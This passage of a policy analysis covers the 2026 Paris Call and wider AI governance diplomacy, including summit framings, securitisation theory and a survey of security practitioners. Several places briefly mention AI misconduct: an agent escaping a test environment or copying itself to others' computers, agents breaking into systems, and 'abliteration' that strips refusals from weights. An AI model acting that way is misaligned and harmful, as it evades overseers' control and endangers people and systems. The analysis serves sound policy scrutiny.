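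The signatories want to include "precursor signals of serious harm", which would presumably cover an agent that tried to get into the hospital and failed. This is sensible because near misses are more common than disasters and companies can learn from them with less harm. It also goes further than anything published about the incident channel between the United States and China, for which nobody has yet said what counts as an incident.

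But the language weakens here. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", yet they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government could explore a mechanism and decide against it without breaking its commitment.

Governments promised to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. It is easy to check whether a government has opened such a channel.

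### The means to shut a model down

The companies' most striking promise is to put in place fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The mechanisms need to work at these stages because a model can do damage before its release. A company that only planned for withdrawing a product from customers would be unprepared for an agent that escapes from a test environment.

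The promise covers more systems than the off-switch for critical infrastructure that participants discussed at Bletchley, but it is weaker. It applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies of an open model and any copy that a model might place on someone else's computer. A person or a monitoring system must also notice the problem before a switch can help.

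The larger gap is that the companies promised to be able to stop a model but did not say when they would do so. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had promised to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. The Call cites those commitments with approval but sets no threshold of its own.

Developers also acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", which edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights and some skill can attempt it, so it mainly affects open models. The signatories include Mistral AI, which publishes open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. The text accordingly balances the risk against the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety, and recommends no particular remedy.

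The signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could have a large effect in the EU, where the AI Act already applies to the largest models, but very little in a country with no such standards. Governments recognised that legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, to protect the people affected and give companies legal certainty.

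### CeSIA's objection that the Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth. The text supports this criticism, since none of its promises has a date and it provides for no penalties, no shared limit on risk and no new body to check what the signatories do. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but thought it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before."

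He has a point about the record, since most of the companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI, had not put the core of their promise in writing. Governments may also be reluctant to press the companies that signed alongside them. Shortly before the Call, Carney had announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the ten company signatories.

The Paris Call's lack of deadlines is a more serious weakness than its lack of penalties, which are missing from every declaration in this series. Without deadlines, nobody can say that a signatory is late. The signatories could have accepted deadlines with little difficulty. The Seoul companies accepted one for publishing their frameworks, which let outsiders count those that missed it.

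Neither the Élysée nor the signatories appear to have answered CeSIA in public. The best available defence is in Macron's interview, where he said that the world was seeing the beginning of regulation for frontier AI, and that France would promote European rules and urge the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same. The Call may thus be a step towards law that its critics are judging too early. But in the same interview he described a separate charter, due for adoption at the Paris Peace Forum that week, under which companies would accept audits and certification of their models before offering them to children. The Call has no comparable check before release, so the companies were apparently willing to accept stricter terms on child safety than on weapons or loss of control.

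The Call is also weaker than a text it cites, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of September. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes what seems to be the same text, a statement that 20 countries issued at the UN General Assembly. Those countries, including Canada, Finland, Norway, Germany and South Africa, wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The same day, Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The Paris signatories kept verification but dropped the institution and the thresholds. In return they got the companies' names on the text, which the September statement did not have.

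### The UN dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, a process governments had agreed on two years earlier. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported record attendance at a UN technology event there the same week. Swiss environment minister Albert Rösti told the Dialogue that AI governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

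The UN took up frontier risk more directly on 23 September, when the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. France held the council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that the most advanced models were showing capabilities nobody had anticipated. The Paris Call also cites that session. Unlike the Paris meeting, the UN includes both the United States and China, but it would have to agree on any text despite Trump's objection to global governance.

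### Britain and Canada rename their partnership

Two governments that trust each other can go further. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, Britain and Canada set out three areas of work:

- compatible standards for AI security
- more exchange of information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the two countries with Australia, New Zealand and the United States
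- regular technical exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods, and possibly swaps of staff and coordinated evaluations.

Here too, the name has changed from safety to security. In 2024 the two governments announced a "Science of AI Safety Partnership", and ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* presented their cooperation as building on the Bletchley Declaration. The 2026 text builds on a "crucial national security partnership" and does not mention loss of control. However, Canada's institute is still called the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and much of the technical work continues under the new name.

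The use of intelligence channels is a more substantial change than the title. It lets the two institutes share results that neither would put in a public repository. Canada could therefore publish what is not sensitive, as it promised in Paris, and share the rest with Britain. The other five states on the Canadian list are outside the alliance, so they would see only what Canada published unless they had their own arrangements.

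### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham has a more ambitious plan. In September he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek one set of global principles and standards, Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reports. On 30 November he named the plan the "Manchester Compact". He wants leaders to agree it at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

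10 Downing Street lists four "guardrails" for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. The first three resemble the priorities of the Paris Call. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami.

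Unlike the Paris Call, a G20 text would have to satisfy both the United States and China. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a December article retelling a Politico analysis, reported that few people knew what form the compact would take. According to the article, Burnham was expected to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move in Miami, where he was due to take over the G20 presidency from Trump that month. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing".

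If Burnham goes ahead with willing countries only, he will have something much like the Paris Call, perhaps with more signatures, but insisting on Washington and Beijing may leave him with principles so general that they add nothing to what was agreed in New Delhi. Trump and Xi have both spoken in favour of some limits on AI for safety, and each might accept a short agreement on reporting serious incidents, though not a new international regulator. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

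### What is settled for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven months after the Paris Call and five months before the Manchester meeting. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, set its broad outline on 12 August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

That decision came before most of the year's diplomacy on loss of control, including the September statement at the UN and the Paris Call, and before the directors of Britain's institute warned that AI could outpace human control. The Swiss have until June to decide how much of this to bring into their summit. Rösti's remarks in July suggest a broad event with many kinds of participant, closer to New Delhi than to Bletchley. A broad agenda can still include frontier risk, as the one at Seoul did.

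Campaigners have been asking for that since before the New Delhi summit. A petition on Change.org, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, complained that the summits had gone from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". The Geneva hosts could meet part of the demand without negotiating anything new. They could ask the Paris signatories whether the public repository exists, whether whistleblowers have a channel, and whether anyone has agreed on a definition of an AI control incident. They could also invite the countries and companies that have not signed to do so, and ask all of them for the dates the Paris text lacks.

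## How far the agendas moved, and the explanations offered

The table compares the main government texts from Bletchley to the Paris Call on four questions. It also includes the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which was not a summit text.

| Text | Who signed | What they undertook | Frontier risks named | Security or competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Identify, understand and "as appropriate" act on frontier risks | Misuse and loss of control; special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | Only "cybersecurity" and "food security" |
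| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Support safety institutes | None | Only "secure" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight | "Safety and security"; no state rivalry |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China, but not the United States or Britain | Continue work on transparency and information integrity | None | Competition between companies only |
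| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | Cooperate voluntarily on access and trustworthy AI | None among its seven themes | "Secure and trusted AI" |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Probably six states, with ten companies; neither the United States nor China | Build a common testing framework and a public repository | Loss of control; hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Safety and security"; no "national security" |
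| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Set up working groups | None | Both, throughout |

The summit series never adopted a national security framing. National security became more prominent elsewhere, in the institutes' names and remits, in American executive orders and in deals over chips and minerals. Governments named frontier risks at the 2023 and 2024 summits but gave them little or no place in Paris and New Delhi, where they focused more on growth, investment and access to AI. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) interpreted the Paris summit this way. After New Delhi, Bologa predicted in *AI Summitry Growth Beats Safety* that countries with something concrete to offer, such as computing power or finance, would shape the agenda. A small group of governments named frontier risks again in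 November 2026, outside the series.

### What researchers have measured

Few studies measure the shift, and nobody seems to have published a text analysis of the summit declarations as a series. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) studied how official texts from the EU, the United States and China used the word "safety" between 2023 and 2025. They recorded which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window, then scored each pair by comparing how often the terms appeared together with how often they would by chance. A score of 0 means they appear together no more often than chance, and 1 means that neither term ever appears without the other.

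Suppose a set of texts yields 1,000 windows, of which 100 contain "safety", 50 contain "health" and 30 contain both. Chance alone would produce five windows with both. The score is the logarithm of 30/5, divided by the negative logarithm of 30/1,000, or about 0.51.

The closest term to "safety" was "health" in the real EU texts (with a score of 0.52) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the closest term to *anquan* was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word to regulate different things: a product to certify in Europe, a system to optimise in America, and part of the country's social and technical infrastructure in China. If so, governments that commit to "safety" in a shared declaration agree less than they appear to.

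However, their study pools all three years, so it cannot show change. The American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order, and their best-connected terms include "right" and "privacy", which sound much more like Biden's policy than Trump's.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked more directly at security language. They used 30 codes to label passages in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times but with "adversary" only once, which suggests that people who write about adversaries rarely discuss regulation in the same passage.

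The count for "security" is weak evidence of how common that framing was, because the researchers picked government texts that discussed national security, risks or threats. They also submitted the article in November 2024, before Trump returned to office.

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) used software to sort policy texts into topics and found that EU documents moved from ethical principles to enforcement and technical compliance between 2018 and 2025. This shift is different from the summits' move from safety to national security.

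Comparisons of the institutes' output rely on judgment rather than measurement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the British institute's accountability as "adequate" and argues that its new name took civil society's concerns out of its scope. It also refers to an American "withdrawal from joint testing", which is too strong, because the United States missed one exercise but later hosted the Network and helped shape its guidance.

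*Position* (2026) lists the renamed institutes and the changing summit titles, and describes both as part of a common move away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. But it adds that "each shift has an independent cause."

### Four explanations and the dates

If changes of government caused the shift, it should have followed the elections, as it largely did in the United States. Trump took office in January 2025 and replaced Biden's order on AI within days. Vance gave his speech in Paris in February, and Lutnick renamed the American institute in June. Carvao (2025) interprets the renaming as a choice of speed and competitiveness over long-term risk mitigation.

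The British case fits less well, because Labour came to power in July 2024 but kept the institute's name for seven months. Kyle changed it 25 days after Trump's inauguration, so the timing fits the American election better than the British one. Kyle gave a domestic reason, calling the change "the logical next step" in a plan for growth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

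Some of the changes came before the elections that are said to explain them. The Bletchley testing statement listed national security before safety in 2023, and in May 2024 the leaders at Seoul were already looking forward to an "Action" summit. RUSI described Paris as "adapting to post-election political realities", but the draft that Transformer leaked, which left out catastrophic risk as the final statement did, is dated 30 January 2025. The French would have had ten days after Trump's inauguration to rewrite it for him, and the United States did not sign the final statement.

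A second explanation is fear of losing to China after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. More talk of an American lead, tests of Chinese models and tighter controls on chips all followed, as one would expect if this were the cause. But Trump took office the same month, so the timing cannot show which event caused these changes. The fear also predated R1. American officials had already given leadership in AI as a purpose of their TRAINS taskforce in November 2024. DeepSeek probably strengthened an existing argument, but it does not explain why Britain dropped bias from its institute's work, or why Trump agreed to talks with Xi while Chinese models were only months behind.

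Companies also had their own reasons to stress China, since fear of a rival country benefits firms that want lighter rules, whether or not they share that fear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that OpenAI, Google and Amazon all appealed to national security in what they told the US government as it prepared its AI Action Plan.

The third explanation is that the hosts wanted a wider agenda. If so, the themes would change with each host but the institutes' work would not. This explanation fits the summit titles best. CSIS wrote that Macron wanted to emphasize optimism about AI rather than risk management, and India chose themes centred on access. If hosts have this much influence, one remedy is for a core group of leading AI nations to take a more active part in shaping the summits, as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) suggests.

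But the G7's agenda shifted in the same way, even though the G7 had a different host each year. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, contrasts the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity with its 2023 code of conduct, which recommended testing for biological threats. The G7 leaders' texts in 2026 did not mention the process that produced that code, according to Brookings' *A Summer of AI Summits Reveals a Widening US-China Divide*. France is also a problem for this explanation, because it hosted both the 2025 summit, which did not address loss of control, and the 2026 meeting, which did, under the same president.

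The last explanation, that the models became more dangerous, fits the summit agendas poorly. If it were right, governments would have paid more attention to hacking and weapons as tests showed greater danger. But they left frontier risks out of the Paris statement while British testers were recording rapid gains in the models' hacking ability. The New Delhi themes also left out frontier risks, in the same month that Bengio and colleagues published their second full report.

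The explanation fits the period after April 2026 much better, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model and companies began to disclose break-ins by their own AI agents. Trump's order on cyber abilities and the Paris Call both came after Mythos. Visible incidents seem to have influenced governments more than test scores did. In May 2026, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other major American party argued in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* that AI had become powerful enough to pose immediate risks to national security.

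Each of these causes explains only part of the record. The hosts' aims best explain the summit themes. The US election best explains why the American institute was renamed, and perhaps why the British one was too. Rivalry with China explains Pax Silica and the chip rule, but not the talks. The G7's similar shift suggests that many governments also wanted the investment.

### Does securitisation theory fit?

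Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in a 1998 book. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise it, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, often the state, and calls for urgent action. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains permission to go beyond normal politics, for instance by acting in secret. The theory is about what people allow once they believe in a threat, whether or not the threat is real.

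Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting earlier work, distinguish between handling an issue through ordinary politics, treating it as a risk, and treating it as a threat from an enemy. Suppose a government learns that a new model can find flaws in hospital software. In ordinary politics, ministers would weigh a rule's benefits against its drawbacks and consult those affected. If they treated the finding as a risk, they might add a safety margin, such as a test before release. If they treated it as a threat, they might classify the finding and ban exports of the model overnight. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find that American agencies used both the risk and threat approaches. Biden's 2023 order was mostly about risk.

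The British case fits the theory poorly, because the government is managing risk under a security label. Kyle announced the institute's new name at a defence conference, but AISI gained no power to compel anyone, and ministers still answer questions about it in Parliament. Proposals to regulate frontier models are going through committees and bills in the usual way.

The United States in 2026 fits the theory more closely. Trump ordered a classified process for measuring cyber abilities, officials told CAISI to stop publishing, and the White House asked companies to withhold models from an ally. The chip rule is the best example, because the bureau that issued it had earlier advised that rented computing power was outside its authority. Even so, executive orders and export licences are routine tools of American government, and the audience was not fully persuaded, since Senator Budd wanted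 the reports published.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that AI might be easy to securitise because people have no direct experience of very advanced systems, so little they know contradicts an abstract warning. By the same reasoning, people should be harder to alarm about tools they already use. The agent break-ins of 2026 are evidence against this, because they involved real systems and made governments more worried.

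The theory also needs adjusting for the competition framing. Exceptional measures usually give the state more power, but here the security argument can free companies from rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that when officials equate a lead in AI with national security, choices with several reasonable answers become questions of survival, which makes the case against regulation nearly irresistible. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The AI Now Institute similarly complains that talk of an arms race is excusing military AI from the standards that nuclear systems had to meet.

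### Was the shift a loss?

There is only weak evidence that a security framing brings money. AISI's budget grew only modestly after its name changed, and the American institute's did not grow at all. Supporters of the framing can argue that it helps because few politicians want to cut a body that protects the country from attack.

Political support is a better argument. The American institute survived and kept testing models under a president who has called warnings about AI a hoax. It might not have lasted with "safety" in its name, though nobody can check that.

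The strongest argument for the move to national security is that testing for weapons risks requires people with security clearance and places where a company can safely hand over a dangerous model. Defence and intelligence agencies can supply these. The best reply is that both institutes had arranged for such help while they still had "safety" in their names, so governments could have kept the experts without narrowing the institutes' remits.

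The first objection to the move from safety to national security is that it leaves out some harms. The Center for AI Policy warned that a malfunction in water management, electricity grids or financial markets could be devastating even without an attacker. A defender can answer that a blackout is a security disaster whoever causes it, and that AISI continued to study loss of control. That is a good answer for large accidents but not for bias, since a model that ranks job applicants unfairly does not threaten the state.

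It is less clear that the security framing pushed out labour issues. DSIT did not include jobs among the subjects it assigned its institute in 2023. Jobs featured most prominently in the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The next objection is secrecy. If officials treat results as intelligence, outside researchers cannot check them and customers cannot use them. The usual defence is that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills would help criminals. AISI's record is a better answer to the objection, because the institute has "security" in its name and has still published a great deal, including comparisons of foreign models. Secrecy therefore seems to depend mainly on who controls publication. In the United States a few officials were able to stop publication, which is a serious weakness if the government also wants the public to trust its tests.

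The framing may also make cooperation with rivals harder. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find that treating AI as a threat to one nation conflicts with treating it as a threat to humanity, because competition between states can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires. They recommend managing AI as a risk instead of looking for an enemy.

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) offers the best reply. It argues that governments need to cooperate for their own security because powerful models are spreading to non-state actors and the resulting dangers cross borders. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing supports this, since each side has a security interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack. But the argument works only while the danger comes from a third party or an accident, because the same concern for security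 leads to chip controls when each government regards the other as the threat.

The losses are therefore uneven. Most came from particular decisions, such as dropping bias as a topic or halting publication, that a security body did not have to make.

### A survey of national security practitioners

A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives some evidence on whether people in national security think only about enemies, as critics of the security framing often assume. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July. All respondents were based in the United States, and 87% had worked or were working for its government, with a median of ten years' service.

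Respondents named hostile actors most often. Asked for the top three threats from AI to American national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. But 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems, which could happen without any hostile actor. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They all answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins in late July, so those disclosures cannot explain the concern.

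The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, 61%, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their own limit. This is the most widely quoted result, and the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts", but 34 people is less than a third of the sample. Some of the 34 also chose the same range for both answers, and only 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit.

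The respondents also do not represent the profession. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and suggestions from other participants, and acknowledge that people already concerned with AI policy may be overrepresented.

About three quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risk (the report gives both 74% and 79%), compared with 44% for international coordination. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. In written answers, several complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what companies told it.

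The 42 people who answered the optional section on nuclear weapons worried most about mistakes. When asked about the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, 62% chose false or ambiguous warnings of an attack, and the same share chose officers trusting AI too readily under time pressure.
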